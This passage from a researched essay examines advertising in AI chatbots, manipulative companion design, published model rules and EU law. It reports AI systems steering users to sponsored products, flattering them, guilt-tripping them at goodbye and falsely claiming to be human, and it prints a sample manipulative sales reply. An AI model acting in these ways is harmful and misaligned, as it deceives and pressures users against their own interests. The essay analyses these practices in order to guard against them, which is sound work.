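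Users may be able to avoid sponsored recommendations by asking the model for a table. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) revisits an experiment in which most of 23 models, after a gentle nudge from their operator, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. A short request for a table stopped the sponsored recommendations in twelve models, presumably because a table makes the model treat every option the same way. But users have to know to ask for one, and most of the book buyers didn't suspect anything.

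### What the chat format added

The large effect on sponsored choices came from telling the model to persuade. When the only promotion was listing sponsored books first, replacing search with chat raised sponsored choices by 4.4 points, which could be chance. These results are therefore weaker evidence about the effect of a human-like manner than they may seem.

But the experiment by Salvi and colleagues did not test human-like cues either, because it did not compare a chatbot that had a name, a voice and a warm manner with one that didn't. Participants also had no history with the chatbots, and the study took only about 11 minutes. No group read the same personalised praise and caveats on an ordinary web page, which might have sold just as many books.

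Earlier findings are mixed. *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) summarises an experiment in which back-and-forth conversation improved an ad's reception more than human-likeness or the style of the ad did. In another experiment, people felt less autonomous using chatbots than websites, especially when the chatbots seemed machine-like. A human-like manner might therefore make a sales conversation feel less controlling without giving users any more control. It could also matter well before the sale by bringing people back and getting them to confide, an effect that a single session with an unfamiliar chatbot can't reveal.

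Other limits make it hard to predict what would happen in a real shop. The books were free, so participants did not have to weigh the price, and books are cheap enough that few people have much to lose from a bad choice. The researchers also asked participants not to look the books up online, which removed an ordinary protection. On the other hand, a real advertiser would pay to reach people likely to want its product, and might do better than the study, which sponsored books at random.

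### Ads in ordinary answers

People also encounter products in chatbot conversations when they aren't shopping. Tang and colleagues built a chatbot that inserts ads into its answers to everyday requests. It assigns the conversation to one of 576 topics, infers the user's interests, personality and demographic details from what they write, and imitates an advertising auction by randomly picking one of ten suitable products. Someone who asks for general travel ideas might get a detailed itinerary for Japan because a Japanese travel company is the sponsor.

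In the experiment, 179 people used a chatbot with no ads, unlabelled ads or ads with a disclosure. Even with the disclosure, 49% noticed no ads. People often noticed product mentions but did not think of them as advertising. Few clicked on the disclosure, which was in a corner of the screen. Several asked the chatbot about the ads instead, so a disclosure that users can ask questions about might work better.

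Participants found answers with unlabelled ads more credible and helpful than answers without ads. Once they learned about the advertising, they called it deceptive and manipulative. A company that relied on user ratings would therefore see its ratings rise when it hid ads in its answers and fall when it disclosed the ads. The same weakness in approval ratings allowed flattery into ChatGPT in 2025.

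*AdSteer* (2026) develops a method for inserting ads into answers and scores the results partly on whether the ad reads naturally and preserves the flow of the answer. It also gives credit when the ad is noticeable, so it does not simply reward concealment. But a language model does the scoring, and the experiments with people suggest that someone can notice a product mention without recognising it as an ad.

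Zac and Gal gave 265 people €15 to buy a piece of clothing on Amazon and let them keep whatever they didn't spend. Some used ordinary search, and others used ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive products. One buyer of a black T-shirt received the message "why not invest just a bit more" from the steering version. People who used AI spent more than those who used search. The increase was largest with the steering version, at over €1 on average, which is a lot on a €15 budget.

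The extra money did not seem to buy better clothes, judging by Amazon ratings, which are a crude measure of quality. Ordinary ChatGPT and Gemini also raised spending, even though nobody had told them to sell anything. Zac and Gal attribute this partly to the products the chatbots mentioned. Amazon's search favours best-sellers, whereas the chatbots favoured established brands, which tend to charge more. A rule that stops advertisers from paying to influence answers would not prevent this, because no advertiser had paid.

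### OpenAI's separate ads

OpenAI does not sell mentions inside ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026) set out five principles. The central one is answer independence, the rule that advertising money does not change an assistant's answers. OpenAI also promised to label ads and keep them separate from answers, keep conversations private from advertisers, always offer a way to avoid ads, and not optimise ChatGPT for the time people spend on it.

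The first ads in ChatGPT appeared in the United States on 9 February, for adults on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads they have responded to. Advertisers see only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) reports that a separate system chooses the ads, using its own language model to interpret what the user wants over several turns and running an auction.

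This arrangement largely meets the objection that users can't skip a pitch. Its closest match in the book experiment is chat placement, which persuaded few people. The arrangement does less to protect what users confide. Advertisers never see that the user quarrelled with a sister, but OpenAI's software may still use the conversation to choose ads. The personal information it uses also varies. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes a version that relies on the current question, the user's rough location and their device, and asks before making ads more personal.

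OpenAI's ad business has grown quickly. By the end of August, ads were running in over 40 countries and earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In most campaigns, advertisers now pay per click or bid for results such as sales, so OpenAI earns more if it can tell who is ready to buy. Ads appeared in 47% of American desktop users' conversations about video games (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows*).

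OpenAI has already loosened some of its original limits. At launch, it excluded ads near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that by August the company allowed some health and finance ads and had changed its rules four times since March. There can be good reasons for such changes, since a blanket ban also keeps out useful products. But sensitive topics are hard to separate from ordinary ones. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, asks how a model could identify them among the billions of personal questions it receives. For example, a user who mentions waking at four every morning might need a new mattress, or might be describing a symptom of depression.

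Ad formats are also changing. In October, OpenAI confirmed that it was testing ads that appear while ChatGPT processes a request (Schoon, 2026, *ChatGPT is adding new ads*). The company's August announcement also mentions "more native" ways for businesses to reach users, an advertising term that usually means an ad resembles the content around it. In January, OpenAI had already suggested that users might soon be able to ask an ad questions before buying. This is fair if users know they are talking to a seller, but the risk is that the seller and the adviser will sound alike when users talk to both in the same window within minutes.

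Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, found the first ads harmless enough but compared them with the modest early ads on Google and Facebook. He thought OpenAI's stated freedom to add formats and buying models left a lot of room for change. None of the changes so far breaks the promise of answer independence, but that promise is fairly narrow. If the assistant gives honest advice about sleep and then asks, "Would you like help choosing a mattress?", it has created an opportunity for an ad without altering the advice.

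### Refusing ads and paying for access

Other companies have made different choices. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compares their official positions as of May 2026. Google places ads in its AI search summaries by default, Microsoft separates paid ads from the assistant's reply, and Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads.

Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* explains the company's refusal to run ads with the example of a user who has trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would look into stress, habits and surroundings, while one that depends on ads would also consider whether the conversation is a chance to sell something. Anthropic objects even to ads kept separate from the answers, because they reward a company for keeping people talking and bringing them back, when the most useful exchange may be a short one.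 It concedes that more transparent or opt-in advertising might avoid some of these problems, but expects advertising incentives to spread once a company's revenue depends on ads.

OpenAI's promise not to optimise for time spent directly addresses this objection, if the company keeps it. That will be harder as advertising grows, because longer conversations have more room for ads.

Anthropic's ad-free alternative also rewards a company for keeping its customers, and companion apps that discourage users from ending conversations sell subscriptions too. But a company that earns its money from subscriptions gains nothing when a user buys an advertised product. If the fee is fixed, every extra message also adds to the company's computing bill, so it wants people to stay subscribed but has less reason to prolong their conversations. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison, because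 its rival's ads help it sell an ad-free product. It says that it would explain its reasons if it ever had to reconsider.

The best-known criticism from inside OpenAI came from Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned on the day the test began. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that she had spent two years there working on safety policies and on how the company built and priced its models. In a *New York Times* essay, she accepted that AI is expensive to run and that ads can be an important source of revenue. Futurism quotes her as saying, "I don't believe ads are immoral or unethical." But she objected that advertising built on what people have told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs could manipulate them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*, she also doubted that OpenAI would keep its promises.

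Hitzig's point about confidences is stronger than the usual complaint about privacy. People who told ChatGPT about a frightening diagnosis in 2024, when it carried no advertising, could not have taken into account that the record might one day help choose ads for them. OpenAI lets users delete their advertising data or switch off personalisation, but this helps only those who think to do it.

The case for ads rests mainly on access. In October 2025, ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, of whom a reported 35 million, or about 4%, subscribed to its Plus or Pro plans, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*. The computing power OpenAI used in 2025 cost an estimated $9 billion or more. If advertising is what keeps a capable assistant free for the other 96%, refusing it would mostly hurt people who can't afford a subscription. An assistant that gives them good information about their options also supports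 their autonomy.

The argument that advertising pays for free access justifies only some kinds of advertising. A labelled box under the answer can also fund free access. Persuasion woven into the answer would have to earn much more than the box to be worth considering on these grounds, and people with less money would get less trustworthy advice.

### Whether anyone has checked the answers

The most detailed independent study of ChatGPT's ads so far is *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, published in August 2026 by Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa. As Communicate Online reports, the researchers created 91 accounts that imitated users from neighbourhoods that differed in income and racial or ethnic make-up, held more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. The ads were clearly separate from the answers, as OpenAI had promised.

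Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to get ads. The odds of an ad were about 2% lower for each additional $1,000 of median household income, and nearly a fifth lower for an additional $10,000. The study cannot explain this pattern, which might come from what the simulated users talked about or what advertisers were willing to pay for. It found no significant link with race, but its sample was too small to rule one out. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), a Brookings Institution article, also examines who sees the ads on the free and low-cost plans.

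An ad can appear in its own box while the answer above it favours the advertiser, so separating ads from answers doesn't guarantee that the answers are independent. The audit recorded which ads appeared, where and to whom. This supports OpenAI's claim that ads are kept separate, but doesn't show whether its claim of answer independence is true. The NYU Stern Center points out that users can't check for themselves whether training has biased the answers towards a product.

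OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that users rarely dismissed the ads. This is reassuring about how users feel, but it is poor evidence that ChatGPT's answers are independent of advertising. Tang and colleagues' participants found answers with hidden ads more credible than answers without them, so trust could stay high even if advertising began to affect ChatGPT's answers.

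An audit could ask ChatGPT the same shopping questions thousands of times before and after a company starts to advertise, and compare how often it recommends the company's products. The repetition is necessary because the answers vary by chance. Comparing free and paid accounts would also help, but it could miss a bias trained into a model that serves both. Because the book-selling models relied heavily on faint praise for everything else, auditors should also measure how much ChatGPT writes about the advertiser's competitors and count the caveats it includes.

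## Design principles that protect users' choices

An audit can show that an assistant has begun to favour an advertiser, but only after people have taken its advice. Designers can act earlier by building products that leave decisions to the user. Most proposals draw on the same eight principles: honest self-presentation, human-likeness that fits the task, balanced options with stated uncertainty, exits without pressure to stay, user control of persona and memory, pauses that prompt reflection, advice kept separate from selling, and training goals that don't reward time spent using the product. Some of these principles have much stronger evidence than others.

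*Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), published by the US nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, catalogues 37 designs to avoid, in five areas. It draws them from earlier research on dark patterns, selecting those that could apply to chatbots.

| Area | Example | Recommended alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Data and memory | Meta AI promised to keep a secret: "Cross my heart" | Collect only what the service needs, and let users review and delete it |
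| Misleading information | Replika advertised a companion that "truly cares" | Say clearly that simulated emotion is fictional |
| Engagement at the cost of autonomy | Replika rewarded users for logging in every day | Build in natural breaks and show people how much time they spend |
| False emotional connection | A companion begged the user not to "leave cruelly" | Use no guilt or simulated distress when someone leaves |
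| Pressure to pay | Replika sent a user blurred "romantic selfies" that required an upgrade | Keep talk of the relationship out of sales prompts |

The examples show that these patterns occur or could occur, but not how common they are. Some of the labels also seem too broad. When ChatGPT and Claude answered a question about furniture by asking for the room's dimensions, Joshi and colleagues classed this as "Privacy Zuckering", which means prompting people to share more than they intended. An interior decorator would ask the same thing, and Joshi and colleagues accept that such questions can be helpful. The taxonomy is more useful as a list of things to check than as a set of final judgments.

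### Honest self-presentation and reminders

Honest self-presentation protects people from acting on a false belief about what they are talking to. The system says it is an AI when someone asks, and it doesn't claim a human past or promise confidentiality that the company won't provide. Joshi and colleagues describe a Meta AI chatbot that repeatedly assured a 76-year-old user that he was talking to a real woman, and invited him to an address it called her apartment. The case reportedly ended in tragedy. A truthful answer would at least have contradicted the belief he was acting on.

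Regular reminders that the user is talking to an AI, which some laws now require, are a different measure because they go to everyone. They can correct users who think they are talking to a person, but many users already know they aren't and learn nothing new from the reminders.

Cheng and colleagues came closest to testing directly whether such information reduces reliance. Their participants trusted advice less when told that it came from an AI system, but were swayed by it just as much. Similarly, the Korean students in Jang and colleagues' study knew that their counsellor was an AI system, but its invented life story still raised their trust when the counsellor had a human face.

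The evidence on attachment is more anecdotal but supports the same conclusion. The woman whose companion threatened suicide was frightened even though she knew it wasn't a person. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, one user described "a slow motion death of a 2-year bond" (quoted from press coverage by Joshi and colleagues). Someone who describes a model's retirement this way knows that it is software. Both reactions are what one would expect if people's social responses are partly a reflex, as Nass and Reeves thought.

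None of these studies repeated a reminder over several weeks to people who were already attached, so they can't rule out that reminders help some users, such as young children or people who are losing track of reality during very long conversations. A trial could settle much of this by giving some new users of a companion app an hourly reminder and others none, then comparing how attached the two groups were after three months and recording how users felt after each reminder.

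Reminding users that they are talking to an AI could also do harm. Someone who opens a companion app because they have nobody else to talk to may take "Remember, I'm not a real person" as a reminder that they are alone. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point, that withdrawing recognition can hurt people whose distress comes partly from others not believing them. This is an argument rather than a measurement, and the effect probably depends on timing. A notice at sign-up is unlikely to upset anyone, but the same words straight after someone has mentioned suicide could end the conversation when they most need help.

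The wording matters too, because "I can't care about you" goes beyond what anyone knows and sounds like a rejection, whereas "I'm an AI" is true and neutral.

Disclosure is probably more useful when it corrects a specific mistake just before the user acts on it. If the sleepless user asks "Can I tell you a secret?", the assistant can say who at the company may read the conversation. The answer should appear in the conversation, since few participants in Tang and colleagues' study clicked on a disclosure in the corner of the screen. But the weak effect of "Sponsored" labels on book buyers suggests that people may still be influenced even when they notice a disclosure.

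### How human-like an assistant should be

A human-like manner can win trust that a product hasn't earned and encourage attachment that the user never wanted. The proposed remedy is to add only the human-like cues that help with the task. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives 14 principles from 106 papers, including the principle that more human-likeness is not always better. Several users of workplace tools saw no need for a human-like appearance, while autistic teenagers practising social skills wanted a realistic partner. In another of the studies, warmth made AI agents more desirable as teammates, even though competence better predicted their performance.

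The review by Zhu and colleagues probably missed much of the research on companion apps, which matters most for this subject. They searched one database for papers with "agent" and "design", or "human-agent", in the title, but research on these apps tends to call them chatbots or companions.

AI systems that advise on big decisions may need fewer human-like cues than designers suppose. In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment, young adults who talked to an aged avatar of themselves valued its reasoning significantly more than its realistic appearance or emotional resonance. How human-like they found the avatar did not predict whether they changed their minds, though the study was too small to rule out a modest effect.

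The principle leads to a dispute over warmth. Joshi and colleagues want every chatbot to have a setting that removes its social and emotional layers, and suggest it could be on by default. Xu and colleagues reply that a colder system is only "differently unsafe". They think harm builds up over a relationship rather than coming from particular phrases, so a system that drily lists users' options can do the same damage as one that says it is there for them, if people can turn to either at any hour for as long as they like. They also expect people who can't find warmth on a well-run service to look for it on a worse one.

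Xu and colleagues are right that a cold assistant can still make someone dependent, but the evidence suggests that manner matters more than they allow. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the relationship-seeking versions made people want AI companionship more without improving their emotional or social health. Toning down talk of a relationship seems to reduce one risk with no measured harm to health. But the trial wasn't about people in acute distress, the users Xu and colleagues worry about most. For them, a sensible compromise is an assistant that focuses closely on the problem and says little about its own feelings or its bond with the user.

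Xu and colleagues would also have systems respond to a person's situation, not only to a label such as "minor" or "older adult". They call it an autonomy situation when someone hands over major decisions or keeps asking for confirmation, whatever their age or diagnosis. This makes sense because a person who needed no special care before a divorce may need it afterward. But the system has to look for signs of weakness, and a company could use the same signs to time a sale. Xu and colleagues reduce this danger by having each assessment expire when the situation ends. A company would also have to keep the assessments away from its advertising and subscription teams.

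### Balanced options and stated uncertainty

The sleepless user couldn't choose the clinic because they had heard only about the six o'clock alarm. To avoid this, a balanced presentation describes the main alternatives, their drawbacks, and how certain the evidence is. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested part of this idea in their future-selves experiment. In the results table, A and B are the two options each participant was weighing. The comparison group did not meet an avatar.

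| Avatars | Result counted | With avatars | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A only | Moved to A | 18.4% | 8.1% |
| Option B only | Moved to B | 15.4% | 5.3% |
| One for each option | Changed their choice | 34.2% | 10.8% |
| Both, plus a new option from the system | Chose a new option | 20.0% | 2.7% |

Only the last two differences were statistically significant. In the abstract, single avatars "significantly increased" movement towards their option, but in the results section those effects are marginal (p = 0.068 and 0.054). Each group had about 38 people, so the 18.4% in the top row is about seven people, compared with three in the comparison group. This experiment is therefore weak evidence that one-sided presentation sways people, though it may well do so.

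The balanced pair of avatars changed the most minds, with people moving in both directions in fairly similar numbers. Balance therefore stopped the system's influence from favouring one side, but didn't reduce that influence. It is unknown whether the extra switching led to better decisions.

The software also wrote each avatar as a realistic best case, so people in this group heard two attractive stories and little about how either life might go wrong. Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend telling users that an avatar shows one possible future, not a prediction, and letting them correct details that feel false. Both ideas are reasonable, but the experiment didn't compare versions with and without them. An adviser that stated its uncertainty would also describe the common regrets of people who had made each choice.

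Interfaces should present options evenly, even when users say they feel in control. In one study, people who met only an avatar arguing for option B felt less uncertain afterwards and reported a greater sense of agency. These changes were not significantly larger than in the other groups, so the avatar may not have caused them. Even so, the one-sided advice didn't leave people feeling pushed.

Adding an option gives people more choice, but it also gives influence to whoever decides what to add. Poonsiriwong and colleagues imagine a careers service that has deals with certain employers and shows users vivid future selves in those employers' jobs. Balanced advice should also reflect the evidence for each option, so an assistant misleads the user if it writes three positive sentences each about a therapy with good evidence and a herbal tea with none.

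### Neutral exits and pauses for thought

In a neutral exit, the assistant recognises a goodbye and answers with one of its own, without asking a question or hinting at something left unsaid. This is easy to build and protects people from guilt and teasers when they decide to leave. It is one of the better-supported principles, because De Freitas and colleagues found that people left sooner after a neutral reply than after any of the five manipulative ones. One wellbeing app used none of the manipulative tactics, which shows that a commercial product can follow this principle.

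The same principle applies to leaving the product. Joshi and colleagues want companies to make deleting an account simple, with no guilt-inducing prompts or irreversible penalties. People also can't freely use a privacy setting if changing it could erase their work. Joshi and colleagues cite a researcher who lost two years of work after switching off ChatGPT's data-consent option, which deleted the whole chat history.

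Pauses are meant to interrupt a session that has gone on longer than the user wanted, or a decision the user is making in haste. During long sessions, ChatGPT sometimes shows a message suggesting a break. Joshi and colleagues criticise the message's design because the "Keep chatting" button is large and black, while the exit is a line of plain text that reads "This was helpful". A tired user could easily miss that this text ends the chat. The message could easily use equal buttons marked "Keep chatting" and "End chat" instead.

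It is less clear how well even a fair pause would work. Zhu and colleagues review research which found that people tolerate non-urgent interruptions badly, and that a high level of unrequested guidance made people more self-aware but made the system seem less useful. In Yang's experiment, many participants never sent a letter once the assistant had openly questioned their decision. Some may have reconsidered, which is the purpose of a pause, but others may have given up on something they had good reason to do.

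Friction is easiest to justify when a mistake would be hard to undo. The sleepless user needs no warning before reading about caffeine, but a pause makes sense before they send a sister a message that cuts off contact, or buy an expensive course at three in the morning. It also matters whom the friction protects. Asking "Are you sure?" before a purchase protects the user's money, while asking it before a cancellation mostly protects the company's. For long sessions, the best pause is probably one that users schedule themselves, because someone who decides in the afternoon to stop at midnight has a reason to welcome the interruption.

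### Control of persona and memory

Settings for persona and memory let people refuse influence that would otherwise affect them without their noticing. Joshi and colleagues recommend making such choices easy to find and reverse, with examples of what each style may lead to. But settings alone protect people only weakly, because most people keep the default and their preferences change. Zhu and colleagues cite a study in which the preferences people stated at the start of a session often differed from what they later did. A companion app could therefore ask again after a month whether someone still wants an affectionate persona, at a neutral time rather than during an intimate conversation.

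Memory can support or undermine a user's choices, depending on how the system uses it. Zhu and colleagues suggest storing people's goals and values as well as their past actions. An assistant that remembers a user wants to be closer to their sister could mention this when they start drafting an angry message to her. Joshi and colleagues describe the opposite use, in which a chatbot brings up a user's past loneliness to keep them talking. Letting people see and delete stored facts helps in both cases, but it doesn't tell them how the system will use the facts they keep.

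One new rule limits how ChatGPT may use its memories of a user. Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, gives the example of a user who has told ChatGPT about a pregnancy and, in another conversation, asks it to write a message to colleagues about a change of restaurant. ChatGPT should leave out the pregnancy. The rule protects the user from unwanted disclosure to other people, but not from the company's own use of the information.

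Letting users control an assistant's persona can conflict with honesty. Suppose a user asks the assistant to play a human character and never break the illusion. Doing so respects the user's choice and is no more dishonest than writing a novel. But if the user later asks "Are you real?", they may be continuing the story or may have become unsure. The assistant should stay in character if the question is part of the story and answer truthfully if it is sincere.

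During role-play, it can be hard to tell from text whether a user is sincere or playing a part. One solution is for the user and the system to agree beforehand on a phrase that always stops the performance. Even without that phrase, the system should step out of the story when a user seems about to act on it outside the conversation, for instance by sending money or travelling to meet the character. This will occasionally spoil a scene for someone who was only playing, but that is better than letting someone travel to meet a character who doesn't exist.

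### Keeping sales and engagement out of advice

Joshi and colleagues recommend labelling paid content and giving it no advantage in placement or ease of use. They also say that a company shouldn't mention a user's bond with a chatbot when selling an upgrade. In the book-buying experiment, labels had little effect and most of the effect on sales came from the instruction to persuade, so the most important safeguard is to keep sales instructions away from the model that gives advice. A separate system can then choose the ads, and a label can show where they begin.

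Training goals matter because a company can remove every manipulative instruction and still train a model to manipulate users. A method like Chai's, which rewards replies that users answer, discourages a plain "Good night" because users are less likely to answer it. A developer could leave goodbyes out of the training data, or ask users a week later whether the conversations had helped. Most of the evidence for changing training goals is indirect. Rewarding further messages lengthened conversations, and adding users' ratings to the training helped make GPT-4o's replies more flattering, but neither result shows that a different goal would produce an assistant that respects people's choices.

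Every substitute measure can go wrong. An assistant trained to keep conversations short might brush users off, and one trained to increase users' sleep might exaggerate the dangers of a late night. A combination of measures, including some that users choose, would be harder to distort than any single one.

Outsiders can't tell from a transcript what goal a model was trained toward. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that the company's published rules include commitments about how it intends to train its models, as well as how they should behave. Critics can hold the company to such a commitment, but they need access to its records to check that it was kept.

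### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents that set out rules and aims for their models' behavior. Knowing whether the models follow them requires separate evidence.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganisation of the company's Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier version, had already said that models should help users "make their own best decisions" and avoid steering them with an agenda.

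The new text is more specific about how to help someone reflect without deciding for them. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model may point this out and help the user think, but it must not treat its prediction of what they would eventually want as a decision they have already made. A model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is "risking paternalism or worse". If the sleepless user asks for a harsh message to their sister, the assistant could suggest waiting until morning, but it shouldn't write a gentle message and pass it off as the harsh one. Yang's scripted assistant did roughly this with the investment letter.

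Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, addresses manipulation more directly. It tells Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency, and to appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It adds that if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong. This test would catch the remark about tired drivers that was timed to sell a sleep course, but miss an open guilt trip.

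The constitution accepts reliance on Claude that a person would endorse on reflection. It says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend who cares about us is, and shouldn't try to increase engagement for its own sake. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it wants them to have other support as well. The standard of endorsement on reflection is close to Dworkin's view of autonomy and has the same difficulty, because months of conversation may have shaped the judgement the person uses to reflect.

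Mowshowitz sees a growing contrast between OpenAI's document, which relies on principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's, which emphasises character and virtue. He regrets that OpenAI has removed instructions to love humanity and be curious, a change the company described as retiring style guidance. Each approach has a weakness in protecting users' autonomy, since rules may not fit cases their writers never imagined, and a model with a caring character may be too ready to act on its own idea of what is good for someone.

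OpenAI gives autonomy as a reason for having its models follow a chain of command. It argues that if models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's idea of what is good for society, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Under the Model Spec, users can override some principles explicitly and weaker guidelines implicitly. This respects most requests, but it offers less protection when the request itself results from dependence, for instance if a user asks an AI companion to act hurt whenever the user leaves.

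There is much less evidence about how models behave than there is documentation of how they should behave. A Chinese news report that cites Reuters, 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), includes OpenAI's statement that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec. For an earlier model, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update made with more than 170 mental health experts cut the responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65% to 80%. OpenAI's new tests cover emotional reliance as well as mental health. The reduction is large by OpenAI's own measure, but it doesn't show how many bad responses remain. If 10% of responses had fallen short before the update, between 2% and 3.5% still would.

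The best evidence about Claude comes from Sharma and colleagues' study of 1.5 million conversations, in some of which Claude confirmed users' stories of persecution. Those conversations took place in December 2025, the month before Anthropic published the constitution, so they can't show whether the new text made a difference. Repeating the analysis on a later week would be a fair test. An independent group could run a similar analysis for ChatGPT if OpenAI gave it access.

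### Two replies to the sleepless user

Suppose the sleepless user writes at half past two, "I'm awake again. Is that sleep course any good? I should probably go." The assistant's developer sells the course, and a clinic nearby has free appointments.

A manipulative reply might read: "Oh no, I've been worrying about you. You're so wise to think about the course, and honestly it's the only thing that works. Tired drivers have more accidents, so don't leave it another night. It's half price until three. Before you go, there's something about your sleep I've been wanting to tell you."

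A reply that preserves the user's autonomy might read: "That sounds like another rough night. The course teaches a therapy with good evidence behind it, though it takes several weeks and doesn't help everyone. My developer sells it, so you may want to compare it with the clinic near you, which is free. You don't have to decide tonight, and I can save both options for the morning. Good night."

| Manipulative reply | Autonomy-preserving reply | Why the difference matters |
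|---|---|---|
| "I've been worrying about you" | "That sounds like another rough night" | Claiming to worry asserts a feeling nobody can verify and may make the user feel they owe something in return |
| "You're so wise" | No praise | The praise rewards the user for considering a purchase |
| "It's the only thing that works" | Gives the evidence, its limits and an alternative | The false claim hides the clinic |
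| "Tired drivers have more accidents" | "You don't have to decide tonight" | The fact is true, but the assistant uses it to hurry a tired person |
| "It's half price until three" | "My developer sells it" | The deadline adds pressure, while the disclosure gives the user a reason to compare |
| "Before you go" | "Good night" | The teaser holds back information to delay the user |

The autonomy-preserving reply still influences the user. Suggesting that the decision can wait makes an immediate purchase less likely, and someone who would have benefited from the course may never buy it. The delay is reasonable because the user is exhausted and the course will still be available in the morning. If the user replies that they have been comparing courses all week and want this one, the assistant should give them the link.

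The user might also reply, "Just tell me what to do." Another list of considerations would then be a poor way to respect their autonomy, since they have asked for a recommendation and can still ignore it. It would be enough to say, "Put the phone down, and ring the clinic tomorrow."

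## What the law forbids and requires

The European Union, China and several American states now regulate AI systems that influence people emotionally, and they differ most over what a regulator or user has to prove. The EU's AI Act bans manipulation only where it causes significant harm or is likely to. China bans some methods regardless of their result. The American laws mostly concern suicide and children, so they give most adults little beyond a notice that their companion is an AI.

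### The European Union: manipulation and significant harm

The main ban, in Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, has applied since 2 February 2025. An AI system falls under it only if all four of these conditions hold:

- Technique: the system uses a subliminal technique, which people can't consciously perceive, or a purposefully manipulative or deceptive one.
- Distortion: the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
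- Decision: the person decides something they would not otherwise have decided.
- Harm: the result is significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to be.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which don't bind the courts, a technique can count as "purposefully" manipulative if it objectively aims to undermine people's free choice. A system that learned manipulation in training can break the ban even if nobody intended it, so wanting only longer conversations may not excuse the developer of the tuned system. The guidelines exclude lawful persuasion, meaning influence that is open about its aims and respects the person's autonomy.

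Harm is the hardest condition to meet. In effect, the Act bans a process harm only when it comes with an outcome harm, which can be physical, psychological or financial. Under the guidelines, regulators should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. An assistant that talks an exhausted user into buying an overpriced pillow may meet the first three conditions and still be lawful under Article 5, because wasting €80 is not significant harm for most people.

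Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It has the same harm requirement, and loneliness isn't on the list. Companies that break either ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act also requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. According to Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, this duty took effect on 2 August 2026. It applies without proof of harm, but it only addresses mistaken beliefs about what the system is.

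Older consumer law may apply more broadly. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans pressure that significantly impairs an average consumer's freedom of choice and leads to a "transactional decision" they wouldn't otherwise have made. Under the Commission's 2021 guidance, continuing to use a service is such a decision. An AI companion that delays a user's goodbye could therefore break the directive without causing significant harm, though regulators would still have to show that an ordinary adult finds the pressure hard to resist.

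On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the directive with a Digital Fairness Act. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the proposal would turn the directive's substance into a regulation that applies directly in all 27 EU countries and add nearly twenty specific obligations. The act would ban dark patterns, with fines of up to 6% of global turnover for cross-border abuses, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026).

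The proposal also covers addictive design, so it is relevant to companion apps. It is not yet law, and the Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome many of its ideas but doubt that its scope and wording are clear enough. They also leave open how well it would protect people who deal with AI agents.

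### China: rules for emotional interaction

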